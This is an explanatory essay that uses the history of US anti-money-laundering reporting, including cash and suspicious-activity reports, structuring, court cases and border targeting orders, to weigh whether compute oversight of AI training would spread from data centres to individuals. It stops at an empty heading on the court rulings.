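# Anti-money-laundering rules as a precedent for compute oversight reaching individuals

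## What is being compared, and what is the argument?

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks and other businesses to identify their customers, keep records and report transactions, so that investigators can trace criminal money. In the United States, these rules rest on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, writes the detailed rules and receives the reports. According to FinCEN's *The Bank Secrecy Act*, that name covers the Currency and Foreign Transactions Reporting Act of 1970, its amendments and several related statutes.

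Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and the chips that supply it. Oversight of compute is much newer than anti-money-laundering rules, and it falls on a small number of chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers. Some of the researchers who worked out how it might operate used banking as their model, which worries some people because bank reporting expanded over time. It started with large cash transactions and grew to cover smaller sums and more kinds of business. They fear that oversight of compute would likewise extend from the companies that run data centres to individuals who rent or own a few chips.

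### A cash deposit

Suppose a restaurant owner brings $12,000 in cash to her bank. The bank had to verify her identity when she opened the account. This duty to check who customers are, and often what they intend to do, is called know-your-customer (KYC).

Since the cash exceeds $10,000, the bank must also file a currency transaction report (CTR), even if nobody there suspects the owner of wrongdoing. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the procedure. The bank determines that a report is due, often from an automated alert. It verifies the identity of the person who brought the cash, collects details of anyone on whose behalf that person acted, and files the form electronically. The form has 57 fields. Name, address and an identification number are compulsory, and the bank should add items such as occupation and gender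 if it knows them. The clerk must check the owner's identification even if she comes in every week. Guidance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, prohibits writing "known customer" on the report in place of identification (FDIC, 2024).

She gains nothing by depositing $6,000 at one branch and $6,000 at another that afternoon. The bank must treat the two deposits as one if it knows that they were made by or on behalf of the same person, and it must count night and weekend deposits as the next business day's. A bank can combine small deposits only if it knows who made them, so the rule also affects transactions well below $10,000. Some banks told GAO that they record the identity of the person at the counter for transactions of $500 or more, and one representative said that many banks do so for every transaction. Three large banks interpret the same rules differently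 and don't collect this information until a transaction exceeds $10,000.

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that depends on judgement instead of a fixed trigger. A bank generally has to file one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 is connected with certain kinds of wrongdoing. For money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, the minimum is $2,000. One ground for suspicion is structuring, or splitting a transaction into smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) forbids structuring even if the money comes from a legal source.

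If the owner deposits $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday, no CTR is due, but a SAR might be. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal bank regulators clarified that a sum near $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, as Mondaq's *FinCEN Publishes FAQs To Reduce Certain Compliance Burdens Associated With SAR Filings* reports. The bank needs some reason to think the customer is trying to avoid a CTR, since a busy restaurant may simply take in $9,500 a day.

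Both kinds of report go into a database at FinCEN, which received 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About 335,000 institutions and other filers send it reports. Investigators and regulators at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database directly, and they ran about 2.5 million searches that year. Certain federal agencies with a deeper connection ran another 61 million. Some of these agencies download the data into their own systems, so copies of the report on the restaurant's takings can sit in several places. GAO found that the agencies must log their use of the downloaded data, but that FinCEN does not track that use. In November 2026 FinCEN confirmed that someone had gained unauthorized access to some of its systems. It had not said whether the intruders saw any filings, according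 to Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury's FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion*.

### A training run

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the chips' narrow supply chain from the factory to the user. ASML alone builds the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. TSMC uses those machines to manufacture the large majority of advanced AI chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A few large cloud providers, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out much of the capacity of the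 data centres that house the finished chips. A developer that cannot afford to build its own data centre rents from one of them.

The cloud provider then learns a good deal about the run without looking inside it. It bills by the chip and the hour, and the customer's order generally specifies the type of chip and how the chips connect to each other. From this the provider can work out the total computation:

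total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × FLOP per second per chip × share of top speed achieved

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a model, developer or customer falls under a rule. It plays the same role for a training run as the $10,000 line does for a deposit. Such a threshold is workable because a provider can calculate the most computation a run could have used, even without knowing how fast the chips actually ran. To illustrate with round numbers, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran for 90 days at 40 percent of top speed. A provider that did not know the 40 percent figure could still tell that the run used no more than about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

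The purpose of the computation is harder to establish, because running a finished model for millions of users takes many chips, as training does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers could probably develop ways to tell training from other work using technical data they already hold. It adds that providers cannot currently check finer details, such as what data the developer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. Similarly, a bank clerk can see the cash a customer deposits but has to infer where it came from.

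Some leading developers own their data centres or have an exclusive partner, so no independent company provides their computing power. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover internal use, so that a developer could not avoid them by claiming not to be a customer and would in effect have to keep records on itself.

### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a place in a supply chain or market where everyone who wants to do something has to go through one of a few intermediaries. A government that regulates the intermediaries does not have to find each user. This works only if the intermediaries can observe the activity and refuse service, and if going around them is difficult.

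Sastry and colleagues argue that compute fits this description better than the other ingredients of AI. Thousands of chips in one building draw so much power that they are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or dataset can make another. The number and speed of chips can be measured, and few firms make them.

Bank accounts share much of this. A deposit has an exact amount, and a bank can refuse it. But people can also hand each other cash, and a small computation can run on a home computer. Intermediaries are a chokepoint only for activity too large to bypass them conveniently, and that threshold can change. The number of intermediaries can also change, and a reporting system with 335,000 filers no longer relies on supervising just a few.

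The link between the two fields is explicit in the AI literature. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, modelled their proposal on the duties of banks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies collect information about foreign customers, which Nover, in *Banking rules are coming to AI*, described as an idea borrowed from finance. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, describes a second version in which AI companies would check the people who use models with dangerous capabilities. The companies might ask for an identity document and report suspicious behaviour to the police. This version would reach individuals from the start, whatever happened to the rules on training.

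### The ratchet argument

A ratchet here is a pattern where governments repeatedly extend rules and seldom cut them back. The argument, as applied to compute, has five steps.

1. Government places a duty on a few large intermediaries. The initial burden looks narrow. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold near the computation behind GPT-4, a model that cost an estimated $50 million to train, and expected it to catch only a handful of models.

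2. The people whom the duty targets shift to transactions or actors below its reach. Depositors split their cash. Egan and Heim foresee that developers could likewise break a project into parts that each fall below the threshold, or buy compute from several providers at once.

3. Government extends the duty downward instead of accepting the loss. The $10,000 line for cash still stands nationally, but in September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order under which money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* notes that such an order lasts at most 180 days, which is why FinCEN keeps renewing it.

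4. Officials find new uses for the data. FinCEN proposed in November 2026 to state expressly that banks may obtain information on the immigration and employment status of a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) points out that the text does not oblige banks to collect this in every case, and that other parts of the proposal would lighten their work.

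5. Governments seldom reverse the extensions. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation; GAO calculates that an adjusted figure would have been about $72,880 in 2023. This may be changing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel in September 2026 that the administration was moving toward looser reporting requirements for banks, as Hill (2026), in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, reported.

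The argument depends mainly on evasion and the official response to it, which would extend a duty from data centres to private people. New uses for the data and the lack of repeal explain why private people would remain subject to the duty. They can also extend it further, because every agency that comes to rely on the data has a reason to want more of it and to oppose giving it up.

A rule's reach can also grow without evasion or any decision to extend it. As the dollar loses value, a fixed $10,000 cash threshold covers more ordinary transactions. Similarly, Egan and Heim expected more developers to cross a fixed FLOP threshold as they used more compute. They wanted regular reviews that could lower the threshold if better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less compute, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

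The two histories also begin with different customers. Banks have always served private individuals, so a rule on large cash transactions produced reports about people from the beginning. The compute customers above a threshold of tens of millions of dollars are companies. Their directors and owners would appear in the records, with home addresses and dates of birth, but a student renting one chip for a weekend would not. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring computation can expose private matters, and they recommend that rules exclude small-scale compute. According to the ratchet argument, regulators would abandon such an exclusion once people began evading the rules.

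The weak form of that prediction is that a reporting duty could spread in compute as it did in finance. Finance provides an example, so this claim holds as long as nothing in law or technology rules out a repetition. The strong form is that the duty should be expected to spread once it is in place, which requires the causes that operated in finance to operate in compute too. Splitting a training run has to be practical, governments have to prefer extending the rules to tolerating some evasion, and officials have to want the records for other purposes. Finance alone cannot establish the strong form, because it is a single case and people who fear that oversight will keep expanding have an obvious reason to pick a case in which the rules grew.

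The strong claim also depends on a series of steps, and the probability that all of them happen falls quickly as steps are added. If each of the first three had a 70 percent chance of following from what came before (an invented figure), the chance of all three would be about 34 percent. Someone who accepts only the weak claim has a reason to write limits into compute rules from the start, such as a threshold below which they never apply or an expiry date. Someone who accepts the strong claim will doubt that those limits would hold, and so has a reason to oppose the first duty.

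## How did a duty on banks become routine reporting on their customers?

Reporting in the United States grew after 1970 as Congress and the Treasury gave banks new duties, placed duties on other kinds of business, and left the dollar thresholds unchanged while prices rose. The ratchet argument, which treats evasion as the main cause of growth, fits some of this history, but several of the largest changes had other causes.

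### The 1970 law and the first rules

Cash reporting is older than the BSA. By the 1940s, Treasury regulations issued partly under the Trading with the Enemy Act required reports on cash transactions of $10,000 or more, or of $1,000 or more if the customer used notes of $50 and above. In 1952 the Treasury raised the lower threshold to $2,500 in notes of $100 and above. The Supreme Court described this history in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), a challenge to the BSA.

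The 1970 law grew out of concern about Swiss bank accounts. Wright Patman, who chaired the House banking committee, held hearings in 1968 and 1969 at which prosecutors and regulators described Americans using foreign banks to evade tax and break securities law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants Congress to abolish the reporting duties, reviewed the hearings and found many anecdotes but no data on the size of the problem. One congressman, William Widnall, noticed that the bill would also affect American banks and asked whether any would testify. Several members objected that reports on domestic cash had little to do with foreign secrecy, but Patman won by stressing the bill's urgency. Cash reports were a side issue in the debate, but they now make up most of what FinCEN receives.

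Congress was also concerned because some large domestic banks had stopped photographing the cheques they paid, and investigators were losing records that banks had traditionally kept for their own purposes.

The Act set no threshold for domestic cash reports. Congress let the Treasury Secretary decide which records banks should keep and which cash transactions they should report, in what amounts and under what circumstances. The Supreme Court observed that the Act would have penalised nobody if the Secretary had issued no rules. The delegation also let the Treasury change the amounts and details later without a new vote in Congress.

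The Treasury issued its first rules in April 1972. Banks had to record the identity and taxpayer number of the people behind every account opened after June of that year. They had to copy cheques and other documents, and keep most of these copies for five years. They also had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Internal Revenue Service. Established customers whose cash dealings fitted their line of business were exempt, so a busy restaurant might never have appeared in a report. However, the bank had to name these customers if the Treasury asked.

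Some of the duties applied to private individuals from the start, rather than being extended to them only after larger targets had escaped. Anyone who took more than $5,000 in cash or similar instruments across the border had to report it, and anyone with a foreign bank account had to declare it with their tax return.

Under the rules, banks kept records that an investigator could see only with a subpoena or other legal process, but they sent reports to the government automatically. To see a report, though, the head of another department had to ask the Treasury in writing, specifying the information, the investigation and the need for it. Today, according to GAO, agencies sign a standing agreement with FinCEN and then search the reports themselves.

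The first change to the rules made them narrower. The Treasury had originally told banks to copy every cheque. A task force then found that investigators would lose little if banks copied only cheques above $100, and the Treasury adopted that limit from January 1973. One official estimated that it would exempt 90 percent of personal cheques. The single $10,000 threshold for cash was also more lenient than the old rule on large notes.

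### Two Supreme Court cases

The California Bankers Association, the American Civil Liberties Union, a bank and several bank customers sued in June 1972. They relied mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. They said that a bank that copies its customers' papers on government orders is seizing those papers as the government's agent.

A panel of three federal judges accepted the record-keeping duty but blocked the duty to report domestic cash transactions. They considered the Act's reporting provisions unconstitutional as written because Congress had given the Treasury the power to demand details of virtually every domestic transaction, including personal cheques.

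The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. The majority upheld the reporting duty under the rules the Treasury had actually issued, which covered only large cash transactions, but left open how much further the Treasury could go. Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, voted with the majority but wrote that a significant extension of the duty would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions" for him, because "[f]inancial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs." He was particularly troubled that officials could see the reports without going to a judge.

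Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought the government had already gone too far. He said that reports from bookshops, hardware stores and drugstores would also be useful to investigators. If usefulness is enough to justify a report, it is hard to say where reporting should end. The Cato Institute counts five justices who had serious concerns about the law: Powell, Blackmun and the three dissenters. But Powell's warning was in a separate opinion and did not bind later courts.

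Two years later Powell wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which made such challenges much harder. Mitch Miller was accused of running an illegal distillery in Georgia. In January 1973 a warehouse he rented caught fire, and firefighters and sheriff's officers found a 7,500-gallon still and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey inside. Treasury agents then served subpoenas on his two banks, which let them copy his records without telling him. At trial, prosecutors used cheques from those records as evidence that Miller's group had rented a truck and bought radio equipment and metal. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective because a prosecutor had filled in blank forms, and that the trial court should have excluded the records.

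The Court held, by seven votes to two, that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records, so it did not rule on the subpoenas. Powell reasoned that the records belonged to the banks and that Miller had voluntarily given them the information in the ordinary course of business. In his view, a person who reveals his affairs to someone else takes the risk that they will reach the government, even if he expected the other party to keep them confidential. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Powell thought the BSA made no difference because many banks had kept such records before the law required it, and the Court had accepted official demands for bank records since 1925.

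The word "voluntarily" is the weak point in this reasoning. A person can choose which friend to confide in, but living without a bank account is difficult, and the law required the bank to keep the records. The majority answered that Miller would have lost even if the banks had acted purely as the government's agents.

Powell did not withdraw his earlier warning. In a footnote he distinguished the narrow subpoenas in Miller's case from a wide-ranging inquiry at officials' discretion. But in practice, customers with no constitutional interest in their bank's records have little basis for objecting when the government asks for more records. Any limits then have to come mainly from Congress, which in 1978 gave customers a procedural right to challenge certain requests, as the law review article *The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978* describes.

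### From a fixed amount to the bank's suspicion

In 1986, Congress laid the groundwork for closer monitoring by making money laundering a crime, banning structuring, and requiring federally supervised banks to have procedures for complying with the BSA. Examiners had to review those procedures at each examination, so a bank could now get into trouble for a poor compliance system as well as for a missing form.

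The larger change came in 1992, when Congress authorised the Treasury to require any financial institution and its employees to report suspicious transactions relevant to a possible violation of any law or regulation. A 1994 law let the Treasury name a single agency to receive the reports and pass them on, and in 1996 FinCEN introduced the SAR to replace the criminal referral forms that banks had sent to several agencies. Banks had to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, half the threshold for cash reports, and the rule covered transfers and other transactions as well as cash. They also still had to file CTRs for large cash transactions, whether or not they were suspicious.

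To decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a bank has to know roughly what is normal for each customer and compare their transactions with that. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* notes that institutions examine billions of transactions, including card payments, to find the ones to report. Most customers are therefore monitored in some way, even though nobody ever files a SAR on them.

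Section 5318(g) of Title 31 of the US Code encourages banks to report in two ways. It forbids a bank that files a SAR to tell anyone involved in the transaction, and it protects the bank from civil liability for filing. A wrongly suspected customer will normally never find out about the report, and could not successfully sue the bank over it even if they did.

A bank that fails to report can face severe penalties. The 1992 law allowed regulators to remove a bank's officers for various BSA violations and to revoke the charter of a bank guilty of money laundering. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties. The Cato Institute describes a smaller case from 2021, in which FinCEN fined CommunityBank of Texas $8 million. FinCEN considered the bank's compliance team of six to eight people too small and criticised the bank for not filing SARs on customers it knew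 to be gamblers. One of these customers later pleaded guilty to charges connected with an illegal betting business that had operated since at least 1985. Cato objects that the bank had to detect someone the police had missed for three decades.

A bank that cares only about its own costs would file whenever

chance of a penalty for not filing × size of the penalty > cost of filing

If a report took $200 in staff time and the penalty for not filing were $1 million (both figures are invented), the bank would file whenever the chance of a penalty was above 1 in 5,000. Nearly all the customers it reported at that level of suspicion could be innocent. The calculation leaves out the harm to the customer and the time investigators spend on a useless report, because the bank bears neither.

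The filing figures are consistent with this, although they don't prove it. The Bipartisan Policy Center looked only at banks, whose legal duty to file SARs had stayed the same, and compared their filings with the trend before the 2001 Patriot Act. On that trend, banks would have filed about 600,000 SARs in 2014, but they filed 927,000, about 55 percent more. The comparison is fairly rough, since it projects a straight line more than a decade ahead from the first few years of a new system. The Center lists several possible explanations, including tougher enforcement, concern for reputation, a preference for reporting when in doubt, and ordinary growth in reportable transactions. If enforcement or caution was responsible, banks were applying the same duty more broadly without any new rule requiring it.

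### Checking everyone who opens an account

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act. Section 326 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. An institution must follow reasonable procedures to verify who the customer is, keep a record of the information it used, and consult government lists of known terrorists.

Banks had been recording customers' names and taxpayer numbers since 1972. Institutions now also had to check what customers told them and compare it with official lists. FinCEN's rules require continuing due diligence after the account is open as well. The identity check has no minimum amount, so a student who opens an account with $50 goes through it, as does a company depositing millions.

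Section 314(a) of the law also lets an investigator with credible evidence that someone is involved in terrorism or money laundering ask FinCEN to circulate the person's name to financial institutions, which then look for matching accounts and transactions. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects. The requests went to 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 positive responses. These searches can cover customers who have not moved a large sum or drawn their bank's attention.

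The immediate reason Congress introduced the account-opening checks was a terrorist attack, not that depositors had been getting around the cash threshold for years. An expansion that follows a shock is harder to predict from the design of the original rules.

### More kinds of business

New types of institution joined the system over the same period. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* lists the main steps. Between the 1986 and 1992 laws, Congress widened the definition of a financial institution to include car dealers and people who handle property closings, and required them to report large cash transactions. The 1994 law required money services businesses to register and made it a crime to operate unregistered. The Patriot Act required securities brokers to file SARs and all financial institutions to run an anti-money-laundering programme. Casinos also file reports, and the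 Cato Institute notes that the legal list of financial institutions includes pawnbrokers and travel agencies.

Some of these businesses must also record transactions much smaller than the ones they must report, which affects people who would never make a $10,000 deposit. According to Cato, money services businesses must record specific information on transfers of $3,000 or more, and currency exchangers must keep track of exchanges above $1,000.

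Evasion is a better explanation here than it is for the account-opening checks. If banks report cash and cheque cashers do not, criminals have an obvious reason to use cheque cashers. In 2001 Congress found a similar displacement, of the kind the ratchet argument predicts. Enforcement of cash reporting had pushed drug dealers and other criminals away from traditional financial institutions, and Congress gave this as a reason for making bulk cash smuggling a crime.

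The wider coverage had a large effect on SARs and a modest one on CTRs. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), depository institutions (banks, credit unions and the like) filed 2.5 million of the about 4.6 million SARs in fiscal year 2023, and 17.6 million of the 20.8 million CTRs. Other businesses accounted for roughly 46 percent of SARs but only 15 percent of CTRs. Compliance Week reported that money services businesses alone filed nearly 1.5 million SARs.

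Hundreds of thousands of businesses have a duty to file or a reason to register, but a handful of large institutions do much of the reporting. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, the ten largest filers produced about 45 percent of that year's SARs.

### What $10,000 is worth now

Official price data can bring GAO's 2023 equivalent of the $10,000 threshold up to date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded price increases of 3.0 percent in the year to June 2024, 2.7 percent in the year to June 2025 and 3.5 percent in the year to June 2026. The monthly increases from July to October 2026, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), add about 1.5 percent. Treating GAO's figure as a mid-2023 value gives

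$72,880 × 1.030 × 1.027 × 1.035 × 1.015 ≈ $81,000

Prices have risen about eightfold since 1972, so the $10,000 threshold has fallen by about 88 percent in real terms. The restaurant owner's $12,000 deposit would have been worth less than $1,500 when the Treasury wrote the rule, too little to require a CTR. The $10,000 figure had been in the regulations since the 1940s, so the full decline is larger.

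GAO estimates that adjusting the reporting threshold for inflation would have cut the number of currency transaction reports (CTRs) by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. If that proportion held in fiscal year 2025, banks and other institutions filed more than 19 million of that year's 21.5 million CTRs only because the threshold had not been adjusted. The thresholds for suspicious activity reports (SARs) date from the 1990s and have also lost value to inflation. Lawmakers asked FinCEN in 2026 to raise the CTR and SAR thresholds, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

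### The growth in numbers

FinCEN's counts for the last four fiscal years include several kinds of report besides the SAR and the CTR:

| Report | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity (SAR) | 4.3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 4.8 million |
| Cash transactions (CTR) | 20.6 million | 20.9 million | 20.5 million | 21.5 million |
| Foreign bank accounts | 1.5 million | 1.6 million | 1.7 million | 1.8 million |
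| Cash payments above $10,000 to a trade or business | 431,800 | 421,500 | 470,400 | 420,400 |
| Cash and similar instruments crossing the border | 128,100 | 143,200 | 152,100 | 132,400 |

Of the two main reports, SARs have grown much faster than CTRs over the long run. GAO found that annual CTR filings rose by about 62 percent between fiscal years 2002 and 2023, which implies roughly 13 million in 2002. The Cato Institute counts almost 2.3 million SARs for 2019, so the total has about doubled since then. Banks and other depository institutions filed 2.5 million SARs in fiscal year 2023, while the Bipartisan Policy Center counted 927,000 bank SARs in 2014.

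The number of currency transaction reports (CTRs) has barely changed since 2022, even though prices have risen. Inflation tends to push more cash transactions over a fixed reporting threshold, but a fall in cash use could offset this effect.

Most of the reports are filed because the Treasury never raised the reporting threshold to match inflation, though it could have done so at any time. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) and currency transaction reports (CTRs) totaled 26.3 million in fiscal year 2025, and GAO estimates that nearly three quarters of these were CTRs that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have eliminated. Those extra reports resulted from inflation, not from evasion or a decision to monitor smaller sums.

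However, the number of reports is a poor measure of intrusion. A suspicious activity report puts a customer under suspicion, which a currency transaction report does not. The identity check at account opening produces no report, yet it applies to far more people than either. Congress and the Treasury deliberately imposed these more intrusive duties, and indexing the reporting thresholds to inflation would not have prevented them.

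## How did splitting transactions bring smaller sums under the rules?

Anyone who knows that banks report cash transactions above $10,000 can avoid a report by bringing in less. According to the ratchet argument, people will do this and government will then extend the rules to smaller sums. Both have happened in finance. But the national threshold for cash reports has stayed at $10,000, and Congress and the Treasury have mostly dealt with splitting by adding rules about patterns, intentions and particular kinds of payment.

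### Getting $1 million into a bank

Suppose a drug dealer wants to deposit $1 million in cash in banks without triggering a single currency transaction report (CTR). If he keeps every deposit to $9,500 or less, he needs at least 106 deposits.

A bank has to add up the cash he deposits at all its branches in a day. If he made 20 deposits a day at one bank to finish within six days, the bank would report the day's total of $190,000.

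He could instead deposit $9,500 in cash each business day for about five months, and no day's total would exceed $10,000. But the bank would see the pattern, and unless his line of business explained it, the bank would have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

If the dealer used 20 banks, each would receive five or six deposits, and he could again finish in six days. No bank's daily total would exceed $10,000, and no bank would see much of a pattern. Congress's 1986 ban on structuring covers this scheme because it applies whether a sum is split among several banks or within one. Before the ban, the duty to report cash fell on the banks, and it was unclear what law a customer broke by staying below the threshold at each of them. The ban lets prosecutors charge the dealer once investigators have pieced the scheme together, perhaps from several banks' SARs, but it doesn't help anyone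 find the 106 deposits.

Paying 106 people to make one deposit each would be harder still to detect, because a bank would seldom know that they were all acting for him. The structuring ban also covers helpers who knowingly take part.

The dealer might also use cash to buy cashier's cheques or money orders, known as monetary instruments, and later pay them into an account like ordinary cheques. A $9,500 purchase triggers no CTR. In 1988 Congress therefore required sellers to verify the identity of anyone buying such instruments with $3,000 or more in cash, a step listed in FinCEN's history of the laws.

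A separate rule covers transfers of $3,000 or more. The sending institution must record the sender and the recipient and pass this information to the next institution. In 2020 regulators proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for international transfers. This rule has less to do with splitting than the others. Once the dealer's money is in an account, he can move it without touching cash, and the records let investigators follow it.

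A lower threshold makes splitting more laborious. If the dealer always stays 5 percent below the relevant threshold, the number of transactions he needs rises as follows:

| Threshold | Where it applies | Size of each transaction | Transactions needed for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Cash reports nationwide | $9,500 | 106 |
| $3,000 | Identity checks on monetary instruments; records of transfers | $2,850 | 351 |
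| $1,000 | Cash reports by money services businesses in some border areas since September 2025 | $950 | 1,053 |
| $200 | The same reports under the first border order of 2025 | $190 | 5,264 |

Someone who splits transactions will probably switch to another method at some point because of the work and the risk of discovery. But people cash pay cheques and send money home in amounts of a few hundred dollars, so the lowest thresholds mostly affect customers who were never splitting transactions.

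### What a customer has to know

The structuring ban applied to customers themselves, which raised the question of what a customer had to know to be guilty. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a Reno casino, which gave him a week to pay. He paid part of it with cashier's cheques bought with cash at several banks, each for less than $10,000. He knew that the banks had to report larger sums, but the trial court did not require proof that he also knew it was illegal to avoid the reports.

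Most judges at the time would have agreed with the trial court. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*, no appeals court had required proof that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful until one in Boston did so in 1993. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Boston court by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The law punished people who "willfully" violated the ban, and the majority read that word as requiring such proof.

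This would have protected a depositor who had heard of the $10,000 report but did not know that avoiding it was a crime. It also made it harder to convict people who were much less innocent. Two employees of a Houston money transmitter had invented customer records to avoid reporting. Later in 1994 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial for them because the trial judge had refused to give the jury the defendants' definition of "willfully".

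Congress undid the ruling in September 1994. The word "willfully" was in a general penalty clause for the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), so Congress gave structuring its own penalty clause and left the word out. Prosecutors still have to prove that a customer knew of the reporting duty and split the money to avoid it, but they no longer have to prove that the customer knew splitting it was illegal.

### Seizures of lawful money

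A shopkeeper who keeps her deposits below $10,000 because she dislikes paperwork therefore commits the same offence as the drug dealer. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could also take the money through civil forfeiture, which lets the government claim property connected with an offence without convicting its owner.

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined how the IRS used this power in fiscal years 2012 to 2015. According to the ABA Banking Journal's summary, the money had a legal source and the auditors identified no tax violation in 231 of the sampled investigations, or 83 percent. Another 7.5 percent involved legal money and a tax violation, and only 9.4 percent involved illegal activity or illegal money. The owners in the 231 cases forfeited $17.3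 million, an average of about $75,000 per case.

Most of the people affected ran small cash businesses, such as restaurants and petrol stations. These businesses accounted for 210 of the 252 cases in which the money came from a legal source, according to Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals*.

The audit shows that, in practice, this part of the law was mostly reaching people who, as far as the auditors could establish, had evaded a report and done nothing else wrong. Among all people who split deposits, the share with honest money may be lower than the audit's 83 percent. The audit covered seizures that rested on structuring alone, and investigators who find drug money will often have a more serious charge to bring. A competent launderer is also harder to catch than a shopkeeper who deposits her takings at the same branch every week.

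The IRS had already changed its policy when the audit appeared. JD Supra reported that IRS commissioner John Koskinen told lawmakers the agency would stop seizing legal money over structuring alone unless there were exceptional circumstances and a senior executive approved. Richard Weber, the head of the agency's criminal investigators, dated the change to October 2014 in his reply to the audit, which Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes. He also said the agency had never broken the law, since the BSA does not distinguish between legal and illegal money.

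Because an agency can reverse its own policy, a bipartisan group in Congress wanted firmer protection. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal a different crime. The owner can also ask for a prompt court hearing. The shopkeeper's savings are therefore safer, but she can still be prosecuted because structuring lawful money remains a crime.

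### From one firm in Houston to the Mexican border

None of these rules lowered the $10,000 threshold. In 1988, Congress let the Treasury lower it in particular areas by issuing geographic targeting orders, which require extra reports. The stated reason was evasion. *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, quotes a congressman who said that launderers were "dealing in transactions below the $10,000 reporting amount".

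The Treasury at first expected to use the power narrowly. In 1989 it planned to send each order by registered mail to the affected businesses and to keep it confidential, because criminals who heard about an order would move to another branch.

Early orders also followed evidence against particular firms or trades. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas reviewed several of them in *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* (2025). In 1991 the Houston money transmitter whose employees later won a new trial had to report transactions above $100. In 1996 money transmitters in New York had to report cash remittances of $750 or more to Colombia and the Dominican Republic, after one transmitter had pleaded guilty to structuring. In 2014 an order with a $3,000 threshold covered the Los Angeles Fashion District, weeks after agents seized more than $90 million in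 cash there.

The border order of March 2025 was much broader. It required every money services business in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California, where more than a million people live, to file a CTR for cash transactions above $200. FinCEN made the order public, and it did not cover banks. An internal memo justified the $200 figure as low enough to cover nearly all the transactions that cartels could use for structuring, but high enough to exclude trivial amounts.

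The order made the businesses it covered report almost everything they did. Novedades y Servicios, a small shop in San Diego that cashes cheques and sends money abroad, had never had a cash transaction above $10,000. Its owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, estimated that the order covered at least 99 percent of its business and would add 14 to 17 hours of paperwork a day. The order applied to her shop for about a week, during which, according to the Ninth Circuit, she lost 50 to 60 percent of the customers to whom she explained the new reports. Some feared ending up on a list of criminals, and some said they would go to a shop in a ZIP code that the order did not cover, and there was one five minutes' drive away.

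A Texas firm expected to go from filing 10 CTRs a month to 3,288. FinCEN estimates that a small business without automated filing needs about 24 minutes per form, which would come to roughly 1,300 hours a month. At FinCEN's 8-minute average for all filers, it would be about 440 hours. The firms that projected these workloads were suing the government and had a reason to estimate high. The government replied that the firms had not properly explored automated filing, and the firms' witnesses said that such software was expensive and took time to install.

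### What the courts decided

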